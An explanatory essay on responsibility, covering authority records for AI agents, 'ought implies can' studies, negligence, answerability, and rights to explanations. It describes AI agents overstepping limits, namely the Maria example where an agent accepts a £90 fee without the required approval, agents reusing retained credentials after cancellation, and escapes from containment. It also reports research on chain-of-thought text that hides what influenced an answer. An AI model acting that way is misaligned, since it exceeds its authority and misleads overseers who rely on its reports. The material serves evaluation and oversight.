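A written order or job description records a task. Authority needs a separate record, such as a letter of appointment or a schedule showing who may approve spending and up to what amount. The FCA's guidance recommends that senior managers review whether each area of their business is assigned to a particular person, and that firms clearly set out any levels of authorisation that staff have. Senior managers who leave a post should write handover notes. A senior manager can be in breach of the rules if reporting lines, authorisation levels or job descriptions are confusing because the manager failed to take reasonable steps.

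Project managers often put these facts in a responsibility assignment matrix, which has a row for each piece of work and a column for each person. The common version uses four letters. R ("responsible") marks whoever does the work, A ("accountable") marks the person who signs it off, C marks those to consult, and I marks those to inform. For the destruction of closed files, the clerk would have an R, the records manager an A, and the firm's lawyer a C. The usual advice is to allow only one A in each row, so that everyone knows who decides.

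R corresponds to task. A corresponds roughly to authority, although "accountable" also suggests that the person must explain the result. That person can lack authority over the decision, as when a local manager has to defend what head office dictated. The matrix also does not show limits, such as how much the records manager may spend or whether she may let her assistant sign, so an evaluator also needs the schedule of authorisation levels.

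### Records for AI agents

People who delegate to an AI agent need to record the same facts, preferably in a form that other software can check.

| Record | Question it answers | Counterpart for people |
|---|---|---|
| Task specification | What is the agent to do, and when has it finished? | Order or job description |
| Permission scope | Which actions and resources may it use, up to what limit and until when? | Authorisation level |
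| Credential | Which agent is this, and for whom is it acting? | Staff pass or letter of authority |
| Approval threshold | Which decisions must go back to a person? | Countersignature rule |

Responding to reports of AI agents that escaped their containment, Burgess (2026) argues in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that authority is only a convention and works only when others comply, just as someone who throws a ball cannot decide that another person will catch it. Authority is still a standard for judging an agent, since an agent that ignores a limit has exceeded its authority. But a written limit alone cannot restrain an agent, so it helps if the record of permissions is also used to enforce them. For example, a server can refuse a request if it finds no permission for it.

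Many online services use a protocol called OAuth 2.0, which lets a user authorise, say, a calendar program to read her airline bookings. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that the protocol suits AI agents badly because it assumes that a person is there to consent and that permission travels a single step, from one program to one server. Developers who apply it to agents unchanged either let the agent reuse the user's access token, in which case the log may not show whether the user or the agent acted, or give the agent a broad, permanent key.

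*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the protocol with separate tokens for the user and the agent. The user then signs a third token, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and can state the limits of the agent's permission and when it expires. A service that receives a request can check all three before it acts.

Such a record can be quite precise. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a user called Alice owns an agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times. When the period ends, the agent's authority ends, but Alice still owns the agent and is responsible for it. Authority can also end early. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sketches a test in which a user allows an agent to query a database for an hour but cancels the task after 45 minutes. The agent tries another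 query at minute 50. In a harder version, the agent has kept a copy of its credentials and tries to use them again.

When one agent delegates to another, the permissions should narrow at each step. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed technical standard, forbids anyone to pass on more permission than they hold. Tomašev and colleagues go further and would let an agent pass on only the permissions the sub-task needs. They also suggest separately specifying which permissions an agent may grant, since an agent that does its own work well may judge other agents poorly. Whether a power could be delegated also decided the Adams case, where the holder of the power to detain could not pass it on.

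It is much easier to list what an agent may access than what it may do. South and colleagues call the first resource scoping and the second task scoping. They recommend formal rules about resources as the foundation, because ordinary software can enforce a rule such as "read-only access to this folder" without interpreting anything. Limits in plain language are easier to write, but people and models may disagree about what a term such as "sensitive data" covers. In their proposal, the user describes the limits in words, a language model turns them into formal rules, and the user checks the rules before they take effect.

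Rules about which resources an agent may use don't prevent it from misusing them. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a system that tries to prevent such misuse by authorising only the operations that the user's task implies. Any other operation opens a dialog asking the user for permission. Harm can also come from a combination of actions that are each acceptable alone. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) reviews a system that tracks an agent's history and budget during a session and refuses forbidden combinations.

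Asking the user for approval more often is not always safer. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people approve requests without reading them. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore give agents standing permission for routine work that is easy to undo. In high-stakes settings such as healthcare, they would limit permission to the task at hand and, where appropriate, require a person's approval first. An approval given out of habit shows that the agent had permission, but it is weak evidence that anyone supervised the agent.

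### Faulty assignments

The records may be complete and the assignment itself still a bad one. Porter and colleagues give four criteria for a proper assignment:

1. It is clear. Nobody can reliably perform a task that the assigner has described ambiguously.
2. It suits the context. In safety engineering, for example, the effort a task demands should be in proportion to the risk.
3. The agent can achieve it with the abilities and support available. A driver cannot take over from an automated car instantaneously.
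4. It does not conflict with the agent's other duties. An engineer should not have to deliver a product on time if she can do so only by neglecting its safety.

These standards are for judging an assignment, and one that fails them is still an assignment. A driver whose job is to take over instantaneously has that task, even though it is a bad one. The judgment that the task is bad matters later, when someone proposes to blame her.

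Safety engineers also look for faults in how tasks are distributed across a whole group. Ryan and colleagues take three types of fault from earlier work. A task may be unassigned, as checking the lifting plan was in the antenna collapse. It may be duplicated, so that two nurses give the same dose, or each skips it assuming the other has given it. Or the assignment may never reach the person or agent concerned. This can easily happen with AI agents, for instance when one agent briefs another without passing on a limit the user set. Ryan and colleagues add prompts, such as "misassigned" and "overloaded", for experts to apply to each task in turn. In the Tempe case, the researchers think the burden on the driver grew because others performed their roles badly. An earlier warning from the car would have given her more time to intervene.

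An agent with too little authority for its task cannot finish it, and one with too much may finish it in a way that nobody wanted. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) suggests asking whether an agent's authority fits its task, and whether someone can see a consequential change before it takes effect.

### A finished task and an unauthorised act

Suppose Maria, who manages a small office, tells an AI agent to get three quotes for repairing the roof and put them in a spreadsheet by Friday. She gives it access to the web, the office email account and one folder. She also tells it that she must approve anything that commits the firm to pay. Two roofers send quotes. The third will quote only after an inspection that costs £90. On Wednesday the agent agrees to the inspection by email, and by Thursday evening the spreadsheet contains three quotes.

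| Record | Contents | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Task specification | Three quotes in a spreadsheet by Friday | The agent completed its task |
| Permission scope | May read and send office email | The system allowed the message |
| Approval threshold | Maria approves any commitment to pay | The agent could not accept the fee on its own authority |
| Approval log | No request from the agent | Maria did not authorise this fee |
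| Action log | Wednesday, email accepting the £90 inspection, sent under the agent's credential | The agent accepted, not Maria |

An evaluator can find the overreach by comparing the action log with the approval threshold and seeing that there was no approval. Someone who checks only the spreadsheet will count this as a success, and someone who checks only the permission scope will find nothing wrong, because the agent was allowed to send email. If the agent had not used its own credential, Maria would appear to have accepted the fee herself.

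*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) builds this comparison into a test of AI agents. For each case, an "authorization contract" records the task and the actions outside it. The test then assesses separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it overstepped. In one case, based on a real incident, an agent posted a reply through a user's account without the user's authorisation.

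If Maria had not mentioned payments, the case would be less clear. A defender of the agent could say that a request for quotes covers the small cost of getting them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) applies a stricter standard. Its participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's goals and seven were overreach, including reading the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. The stricter standard seems right for Maria's agent too, because being useful does not make an act authorised. But an evaluator should then also criticise Maria's instructions, which would have failed the first of the four criteria.

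A system like the one in *Beyond OAuth* is meant to stop the acceptance before it goes out and refer it to Maria. She would then have had two quotes and a question to answer on Wednesday, as she intended when she gave her instructions.

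## Skill and obligation

Maria gave her agent a task and limited its authority in a single message. She could not have given it a skill that way, because an agent has a skill only if it can actually do the thing. People also say "your skill gives you a responsibility", which is Davis's example of skill as a sense of "responsibility". This sense seems odd, since a locksmith isn't responsible for her neighbours' doors. Davis quotes the philosopher John Ladd, who held that moral responsibilities often fall on one person rather than another because of a difference in power, usually "superior knowledge and ability to affect outcomes".

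Ladd seems to be right that skill can create a duty. Suppose a doctor and an accountant are sitting together on a flight home from holiday when a passenger across the aisle collapses. Nobody has given the doctor the task of treating him, and she has no authority in the cabin. Most people would still expect more of her than of the accountant, and the two differ only in skill.

Skill creates an obligation only in combination with other facts. For example, a doctor has a duty to help a passenger when he needs help, she is within reach, and helping would be only a small burden. If a cardiologist is already treating him, or the doctor's own child is choking, she has the same skill but perhaps no duty to use it on him. If skill were enough by itself, doctors could never take a holiday, because someone somewhere always needs a doctor.

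Obligation can also exist without skill. A father ought to see that his sick daughter gets treatment, although he cannot treat her himself. The two notions also justify different responses, since we may ask a skilled stranger for help but may demand it from someone with an obligation. Skill therefore passes the test for a separate notion, although it matters morally mainly as a reason to place an obligation on one person rather than another.

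### Seeing to it

Van de Poel defines an obligation as having to see to it that some state of affairs holds, a definition he took from the political philosopher Robert Goodin. Goodin called such duties "task-responsibilities", a name van de Poel avoids because he distinguishes obligations from tasks.

Suppose a nurse has the task of recording the temperature of a clinic's vaccine fridge every morning and evening, while the pharmacist must see to it that the vaccines are fit to use. If the fridge fails at midnight, the nurse has still done her task, provided she took both readings. The pharmacist has to satisfy herself that some arrangement will keep the vaccines cold, check now and then that it still works, and change it if it doesn't. If she did none of this and the fridge happened to run for a year without failing, the vaccines would be fit to use, but she would not have seen to it. An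 evaluator judging whether she met her obligation therefore has to look at her precautions as well as the vaccines.

Van de Poel gives three sources for such obligations. The first is consequentialist, in that we distribute obligations in whatever way will produce the best results, often to the people with the most skill. The second is a duty the agent already has, such as not to endanger others. The third is the agent's own initiative, as when someone makes a promise or volunteers. Davis thinks engineers acquire most of their professional responsibility in this last way, by taking it on together as a profession.

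The source of an obligation affects when it ends. If the doctor on the plane ought to help only because she is the best person available, her obligation ends when the cardiologist arrives. But if she has promised the passenger's wife to stay with him until they land, she is still obliged to stay unless the wife releases her.

### Does "ought" imply "can"?

Many philosophers believe that nobody can be obligated to do something they are unable to do. Cohen (2017), in *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, states the principle as the claim that, necessarily, if an agent ought to do something at time *t*, then at *t* the agent can do it. "Can" covers opportunity as well as skill, since a strong swimmer cannot rescue someone a mile away. If the principle is true, an evaluator who discovers that an agent could not do something can conclude, without considering anything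 else, that the agent had no obligation to do it.

*Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (Buckwalter and Turri, 2015) tests whether ordinary people accept the principle that "ought" implies "can". In the first experiment, 80 Americans read about Walter, who promises to pick Brown up from the airport but is unable to go, because of a serious car accident in one version and clinical depression in the other. Participants chose among four statements that combined "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". Of those who read about the accident, 80% chose "obligated but not able", as did 88% of those who read about the depression. The depression result is weaker evidence against the principle, because only 32% of that group agreed that Walter was "literally unable" to go.

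The pattern persisted in later experiments. When a girl was drowning and no human could have swum fast enough to save her, 95% still said the only man nearby ought to save her but was unable to. When the man was suddenly paralysed, 78% said he was *morally* obligated but unable, whereas 74% said he was neither *legally* obligated nor able, so participants were not simply agreeing with anything that contained the word "obligated". They also distinguished obligation from blame. In the final experiment, 85% said Walter was obligated but unable after his accident, while 97% of those asked about blame said he was unable and not blameworthy. Buckwalter and Turri conclude that people ordinarily reject "ought implies can" but may accept "blame implies can".

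Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, object that "obligated but not able" is the answer that best summarises the story, in which Walter acquires an obligation and then has an accident. People can choose it without believing that he is still obligated in hospital. When they repeated the experiment and asked people who had chosen this answer whether they meant that Walter was *still* obligated after the accident, 23 of 31 said no.

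In a revised design, participants first confirmed that the agent was unable to act, and then chose between "still obligated, even if he is unable" and "not obligated, because he is unable". The table compares the results for four similar stories.

| Story | Obligated but unable, original design | Still obligated, revised design |
|---|---|---|
| Walter's promise, after the accident | 80% | 1% |
| Paralysed playground safety worker who sees broken glass | 88% ("duty"), 98% ("ought") | 14% |
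| Lifeguard who can reach only one of two swimmers | 93% | 21% |
| Paralysed bystander and a drowning girl | 88% | 27% |

The "because" and "even if" clauses might have pushed people towards the philosophers' answer. Kurthy and colleagues removed both from the playground story, and 84% still said that the worker was not obligated. So the original design seems to have exaggerated how many people reject the principle.

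Some people in the minority gave reasons such as "That's his job." A paralysed safety worker still has his job, so they are right about his task. Kurthy and colleagues similarly suggest that these people had in mind the duties that normally go with the role. Others thought he should call out to the children, which is a different obligation from removing the glass. Neither answer shows that anyone believes in obligations that are impossible to meet.

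The principle is harder to defend when people cause their own inability. In *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016) describe Adams, who has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version he leaves on time and his car breaks down, and in the other he decides he doesn't want lunch and stays at home until 11:45. Participants rated how far they agreed that, as of 11:45, Adams still ought to keep the appointment. When his car had broken down, 68% disagreed, but when he had stayed at home on purpose, 60% agreed. One participant commented that Adams wouldn't be able to keep the appointment but still ought to.

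*An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016), by four members of the same team, concludes that "ought" does not entail "can" in the way that "bachelor" entails "man". Competent speakers will not call a woman a bachelor, but they do say that Adams ought to do what they know he cannot do. Henne and colleagues suspect that philosophers accept the principle because they confuse obligation with blame, and overlook cases in which people are to blame for their own inability.

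Cohen defends the principle with a follow-up study by Michael Hannon. Most participants (70%) again agreed that Adams still ought to meet Brown. But when Hannon asked what they meant, 58% of those who had agreed chose the explanation that Adams ought to *have met* Brown, because he should have left earlier. So fewer than a third of the sample could have meant that Adams was obligated at 11:45 to do something impossible.

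Some opponents of the principle offer a compromise: "ought" only suggests "can", just as "some guests left" suggests that not all of them did. A speaker can cancel such a suggestion by adding "in fact, they all did". King, in *'Ought Implies Can'*, argues that the link between "ought" and "can" fails this test and others. *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (2024) offers a different compromise, that the principle is true in some contexts and false in others. One argument for the principle is that it explains why nobody can rationally deliberate about doing the impossible. That is a good reason to apply it to Adams when he is deciding at 11:45 what to do next, but a weaker reason for Brown to apply it when judging him afterwards.

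An evaluator can avoid much of the dispute by asking when the agent was last able to act. Both sides can accept that Adams could have left at 11:30, ought to have done so, and did not. Similarly, a lifeguard who cannot swim may have no obligation to swim out to a drowning child, but he ought to have refused the job or learned to swim. An evaluator who finds that an agent was unable to act should therefore look for an earlier failure, and dismiss the obligation only if there was none.

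### Measuring skill

People usually judge a doctor's skill from examinations, supervised practice and later results, allowing for how ill the patients were. Developers usually test an AI system on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with known answers. Both methods provide evidence about skill only under the conditions of the test, so the evidence is more useful when those conditions closely resemble the work.

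In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that coordinates several AI agents. They act like a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80% and 47%. Park (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, puts the number of journal cases at 304 and adds that physicians without reference materials got 22% right.

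This is a large difference in skill at diagnosing written cases. However, the physicians worked alone, and the study did not test the specialists or teams that hospitals normally use for cases this hard. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also points out that a simulation cannot establish what happens to patients. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models and that the best results used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The score therefore applies only to the combination of models and software tested, and a hospital that changes the model needs a new test.

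Even a perfect score would not show that MAI-DxO has authority or an obligation. A medical student who comes top in every exam still may not prescribe drugs, because nobody has authorised her to, and she has no obligation to a patient on a ward where she doesn't work. MAI-DxO likewise has neither authority nor an obligation until a hospital gives it a role. If an AI system cannot be a moral agent, any obligation to use its skill well must fall on people or institutions.

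### What the gap asks of a hospital

A hospital already has an obligation to ensure that its patients receive competent care. A better diagnostic tool can change what that obligation requires without creating a new one. On Ladd's view, the hospital's duties should grow with its power to affect outcomes. The excuse that nobody on its staff could recognise a certain rare disease becomes weaker if the staff could have consulted a program that recognises it.

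The strongest argument for adopting the system at once is that it would correctly diagnose 47 more of every 100 hard cases than the physicians in the study did. But the percentages do not show which cases each got right, so the 17 that the system missed could include some that a physician would have caught. A hospital that replaced its physicians with the system might harm those patients. Using the system as a second opinion reduces that risk if doctors can tell when to believe it.

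How much the study matters also depends on what a hospital would otherwise do. A large teaching hospital can send a baffling case to a panel of specialists, and the study doesn't show whether MAI-DxO would outperform the panel. In a small rural hospital, the realistic alternative may be a single general physician with a textbook, which is close to the comparison Microsoft made. The small hospital therefore has more reason to act on the study, although transferring the patient might still be better.

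For now, the evidence seems to support a duty to investigate the system more than a duty to adopt it. A hospital could run the system on old cases with known diagnoses, compare its answers with those of the hospital's own teams, and count the unnecessary tests it recommends. Microsoft has also arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. If patients there do better with the system, other hospitals will need a good reason not to use it, such as cost or a different mix of patients.

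### Negligence

In cases of negligence, skill and obligation together determine what an agent should have done. In *'But What Does that Say About Me?'*, Greenberg defines legal negligence as the breach of a duty of care that harms the person to whom the agent owed the duty. In one of his examples, a doctor prescribes a drug without finding out that her patient is allergic to it. She had an obligation to take care with his treatment and the skill to know that she should ask about allergies. A visitor who hands him the same tablet may have neither that obligation nor that skill.

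She did not realise that she was doing anything dangerous, and some legal theorists doubt that anyone should be punished for harm they never foresaw. Hart replied that her responsibility depends on whether she had "the normal capacities, physical and mental" for doing what the law requires, and a fair opportunity to use them. These include the ability to stop and think, to remember what needs doing and to tell a dangerous situation from a harmless one. If she had those capacities and that opportunity, "I just didn't think" is no excuse, because she could have thought. Hart would excuse her if there were evidence that, for example, her memory was defective.

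His capacity standard applies to punishment. Civil courts, which decide who must pay compensation, can be stricter, and in England they hold a learner driver to the standard of a competent one. An evaluator should therefore distinguish what the role required from what the person could manage. Someone can do everything she can and still fall short of the role's standard.

Hart's student Joseph Raz drew the boundary differently. He held that people are responsible for lapses within their "domain of secure competence", meaning the things they can normally do easily. A driver who forgets to check his brakes and runs into the car ahead is responsible for the collision, because remembering was well within his powers. He would not be responsible if the onset of dementia had made remembering extraordinarily hard. In *Responsibility without Consciousness* (2016), Lacey describes a third view, from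 the philosopher George Sher. Sher holds that an agent is responsible for ignoring evidence that her act is wrong if ignoring it falls below an acceptable standard and her own settled attitudes or traits help to cause the failure.

Greenberg objects that neither Hart nor Raz explains why such a lapse reflects badly on the person. He would blame the person only if the lapse also showed ill will or too little good will. But an evaluator can first find that the doctor failed to do what she should have done, and then decide whether she deserves blame.

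Suppose a general physician misses a rare disease that MAI-DxO would probably have identified. She had an obligation to take care, but few general physicians could have made the diagnosis, so missing it was not negligent. Failing to refer the patient may have been negligent if she could see that the case was beyond her expertise and a specialist was available. Whether she should also have consulted the program depends on whether the hospital had given her access to it and whether the evidence for it was by then good enough that a careful physician would have used it.

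## Answerability for reasons

The physician who missed the rare disease may have a good explanation. Perhaps she wanted to refer the patient and he refused. She is answerable for the decision, so her patient may ask her to explain it before anyone has shown that she was at fault.

### Duff's two stages

The legal philosopher Antony Duff built a theory of criminal law on the difference between having to answer for something and deserving condemnation for it. *Answering for Crime* (Duff, 2007) calls the first, which is answerability, "responsibility" and the second "liability". "Liability" here means openness to blame or a criminal conviction, not a duty to pay compensation.

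In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), Duff imagines that you come home to find your parked car damaged, and a neighbour admits to driving into it. You should not blame him straight away, but you may expect him to explain, and you may criticise him if he shrugs and walks off. He might offer a justification, such as that he swerved to avoid a small boy, which would mean that hitting the car was the right thing to do. Or he might offer an excuse, such as that his steering suddenly failed although he maintains his car conscientiously, which would mean that he had no good reason to hit the car but was not at fault. Either way, he accepts that he has to answer for the damage. If he has neither a justification nor an excuse, you may blame him.

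You might also reject the driver's answer because there was no boy in the road, or because he swerved to avoid a snail, which was not a good enough reason to hit a car. If his steering failed because he never had it checked, you can accept that he could not have avoided the collision and still blame him for neglecting his car.

Duff holds that a person is answerable only to those with the standing to call her to account, and only for matters that concern them. A doctor's patients and colleagues can demand her reasons for prescribing a drug, but she can tell an acquaintance who does so at dinner that it is none of his business. Even her patients cannot demand that she justify her religious beliefs.

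In ordinary life, causing harm is enough to make a person answerable. If a running child pushes a guest into your vase, you can still expect the guest to tell you what happened. In a criminal court, however, the prosecution must usually prove that the defendant did the act and had the state of mind that the offence requires, such as intention or recklessness, before he has anything to answer for.

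Some British statutes make defendants answerable earlier. Under a 1964 law, a person carrying an illegal drug was guilty even if he reasonably believed it was baking powder. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, which replaced that law, acquits him if he proves that he neither knew, suspected nor had reason to suspect that he had a controlled drug. Duff says that such a law makes answerability strict without making liability strict. Critics think it violates the presumption of innocence. Duff replies that defendants already have to produce evidence of self-defence or duress, and that people outside court must routinely explain harm they caused by accident. This last comparison is not fully convincing, because people outside court don't risk prison if they cannot prove their explanation.

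In *O Call Me Not to Justify the Wrong*, Duarte D'Almeida argues that Duff's account, which uses answerability to distinguish criminal offences from defences, is descriptively false. Even if this criticism is right, the distinction between answerability and blame holds outside court, as it did for the THERAC-25 engineers.

A neighbour who gives a good answer is not to blame, but may still have to pay for the car. The answer can also shift the inquiry to someone else, such as the manufacturer if the steering failed despite good maintenance.

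### Kenneth Parks

In the early hours of 24 May 1987, Kenneth Parks, a 23-year-old Canadian, drove 23 kilometres to the home of his wife's parents. He killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and seriously injured his father-in-law. Then he drove to a police station and told the officers that he had killed two people and that it was all his fault. He had been on excellent terms with his parents-in-law, who were expecting him for supper that day to discuss his money troubles.

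At Parks's trial, five expert witnesses testified that he had been sleepwalking, and the prosecution called nobody to contradict them. The jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal in *R. v. Parks* (1992).

Three of the judges noted that although lawyers call automatism (acting without conscious control) a "defence", it belongs to the requirement that a criminal act be voluntary. Parks was therefore claiming that the killing was not something he did as an agent at all, which is not an excuse in Duff's sense. Duff makes the same point about a driver whose unforeseeable fit leaves him unconscious at the wheel. The neighbour with the faulty steering does offer an excuse, because he admits that he hit the car and explains why he should not be blamed. Parks had to produce some evidence that he was sleepwalking, and the prosecution then had to prove that he had acted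 voluntarily.

*The Roots of Responsibility* (2022) explains why sleepwalking differs from excuses such as ignorance or compulsion. To account for one's conduct is to identify the reasons that guided it. A bank clerk threatened with death by robbers can do that, but a sleepwalker, who could not be guided by reasons at the time, has none to give. Duff, in *Excuses, Moral and Legal*, similarly treats insanity as an exemption from having to answer, not as an excuse.

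Parks could not answer for the killing. But if he had known that he became violent in his sleep, others could have asked why he took no precautions, because he would have made that decision while awake.

### Justifying and explanatory reasons

A justifying reason counts in favour of a decision, while an explanatory reason helps to account for why the decision occurred. An explanatory reason can be anything from a sound argument to tiredness, prejudice or a fault in a program. The experts gave only an explanatory reason for Parks killing his mother-in-law, since sleepwalking caused the killing without counting in favour of it. The boy in the road was both kinds of reason: he was a good reason to swerve, and the neighbour swerved because of him.

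The reason that explains a decision can also differ from the reason that justifies it. Suppose that a manager rejects a job applicant because she dislikes his accent, and learns a week later that he forged his degree. Her dislike of his accent explains the rejection, but only the forgery justifies it. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent is justified if she had a good reason available but acted for a different one. Whichever view is right, if the applicant asks for her reasons, she does not answer him by mentioning only the forgery. She has to say what moved her to reject him and defend it as a good reason.

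Suppose that a credit-scoring program gives a customer a low score because he has moved house three times in two years. An engineer may be able to calculate how many points he lost for each move. That explains the score, but it does not show that moving house is a good reason to refuse him a phone contract. The program's output does not contain that justification, so the people who chose to use the program have to argue that frequent movers often fail to pay, that the prediction is accurate enough to act on, and that it is fair to use it for a contract worth a few euros a month.

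An explanation written after a decision may give neither the reasons that explain it nor the reasons that justify it. Suppose a firm has a language model rank job applicants and then asks it why Clara came below David. The model replies that Clara has less experience leading a team. This reply is new text, and it may not describe how the model produced the ranking. If David came first only because his application was first in the file, the reply does not explain the ranking. If the job involves no leadership, the reply does not justify the ranking either.

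### What an evaluator can check

A plausible explanation doesn't show whether the stated reasons affected the decision, so an evaluator has to test it. If a bank's program refuses a loan and gives low income as the reason, she can submit the same application with a higher income. If the program now approves the loan, income mattered. If it still refuses, income may still have mattered, because the applicant's debts might have been enough for a refusal on their own. She can test this by changing both income and debts.

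The evaluator should also change details that the explanation leaves out. If the program approves the loan when she changes only the applicant's postcode, the bank has given him an incomplete answer, even if his income mattered too. This test is harder to run on a loan officer, who will remember the first application, but the evaluator can compare the officer's decisions on similar applicants and read any notes made at the time.

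Answerability also depends on whether someone with standing can contest the decision. The applicant needs to receive reasons he can understand while there is still time to object, and he needs access to someone with the authority to reverse the refusal. If he can speak only to a call-centre worker who reads the reasons aloud, he has an explanation, but nobody is answering to him for the decision.

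### Experiments on language models' stated reasoning

Many language models write a "chain of thought", a passage of reasoning before the final answer. It looks like a record of the model's reasons, and researchers test whether it is one by introducing something intended to influence the answer and checking whether the chain of thought includes that influence.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a typical design. The researchers give a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then repeat the question, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a different option, which they pick at random. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the chain of thought reflects the hint's influence.

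Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a well-known experiment of this kind with six types of hint (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time, though both models are now old.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the chain of thought with the answer that the user sees. Its data come from 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and 498 questions, each paired with one of six types of misleading hint. The hints include flattery of the user's opinion, information hidden in metadata, and clues about how a grader will mark the answer. In 10,506 cases a model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. The thinking text and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of them, with large differences between models:

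| Model | Cases | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash | 757 | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 819 | 93.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 609 | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,208 | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,324 | 19.6% |

With differences this large, an evaluator needs results for the specific model an organisation uses. The overall figure may also include cases where the hint had no effect. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* counts a model as influenced when its answer matches the hint and is wrong, but a model can make the same mistake without a hint. The Stanford professor design avoids most of this problem by requiring the model to switch its answer.

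Earlier results also vary with the test conditions. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, but the comparison covered only one type of hint and one set of questions.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes the usual interpretation of these experiments. It argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and points out that a model may mention the hint only in a final check, after reasoning that the hint did not affect. Searching for mentions of the hint can therefore mislead in both directions. This criticism of the method is fair, but it is less reassuring to someone the decision affects. If a bank's explanation is accurate as far as it goes but omits the applicant's postcode, the applicant still cannot challenge its use.

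Other researchers intervene on the reasoning itself. According to *Lie to Me*, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them and paraphrased them. If a serious mistake in the reasoning does not change the answer, the answer probably did not depend on that reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) restarts the model from different points in its reasoning and generates many continuations. Researchers can then compare the final answers to see which sentences shift the result. This can help detect a hint that the model never mentions but that makes one answer slightly more likely at each step.

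All of these experiments are about explanations. A model could accurately report every influence on its answer and still have bad reasons for that answer. An accurate report also would not show that the model is answerable to anyone.

### Who owes the answer

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued in 2020 that discussions of responsibility for AI focus too much on the agent who acts and too little on the person affected, whom he calls the responsibility "patient". On his relational view, the people who develop and use AI owe explanations to the people its decisions affect. A machine that produces explanations is useful because it helps people give their own. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program should be able to tell her patient why she followed its advice, and a hospital that buys a program nobody there can explain makes this harder.

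The contrary view is that the system itself should answer, as participants in the bail surveys wanted AI systems to do. The philosopher Daniel Tigard argues that some machines should be designed to recognise and respond to people's demands for answers, which he calls "technological answerability". The machine may be the best source of information. For example, a doctor often cannot know which symptoms led a program to suggest a rare disease, so a patient may learn more from questioning the program directly than from asking the doctor.

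Much of this is compatible with Coeckelbergh's view, because people need information from the program to explain its decisions. The remaining disagreement is over whether a program can *owe* an answer. If AI systems have no moral duties, as Porter and colleagues hold, they cannot owe one. And if Smith is right that answerability is the whole of moral responsibility, calling a program answerable in the full sense would imply that it is a morally responsible agent, which is a lot to infer from its ability to generate explanations. Having people answer also has a practical benefit, because the hospital can apologise, change its procedures and stop using the program if the patient shows that the reasons were bad. For now, an evaluator should identify the person or organisation that must answer, and use the program's explanations as evidence when checking the answer.

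### Legal rights to an explanation

European Union law already places this duty on organisations. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided this information. The court that had to enforce this finding was unsure what the firm must disclose, so it asked the EU's highest court.

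*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises the court's ruling of 27 February 2025. Under the ruling, a firm that assesses credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. An evaluator can test a loan program in the same way, by changing the data and comparing the results. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise or intelligible explanation. A firm that considers the information a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

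The words "actually applied" exclude a plausible story composed afterwards. The description of the procedure must be accurate, but it does not have to justify the procedure. Once the customer learns what the firm did, they can argue that it was wrong.

The ruling applies to automated decisions. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that the relevant GDPR rule covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court read this broadly, holding that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. A scoring firm therefore cannot avoid the rule just because its client sends the refusal.

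Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, adds a right to an explanation from the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. This right also covers decisions in which a human took part, as the compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes.

| | GDPR right of access | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions with such effects that a deployer bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems |
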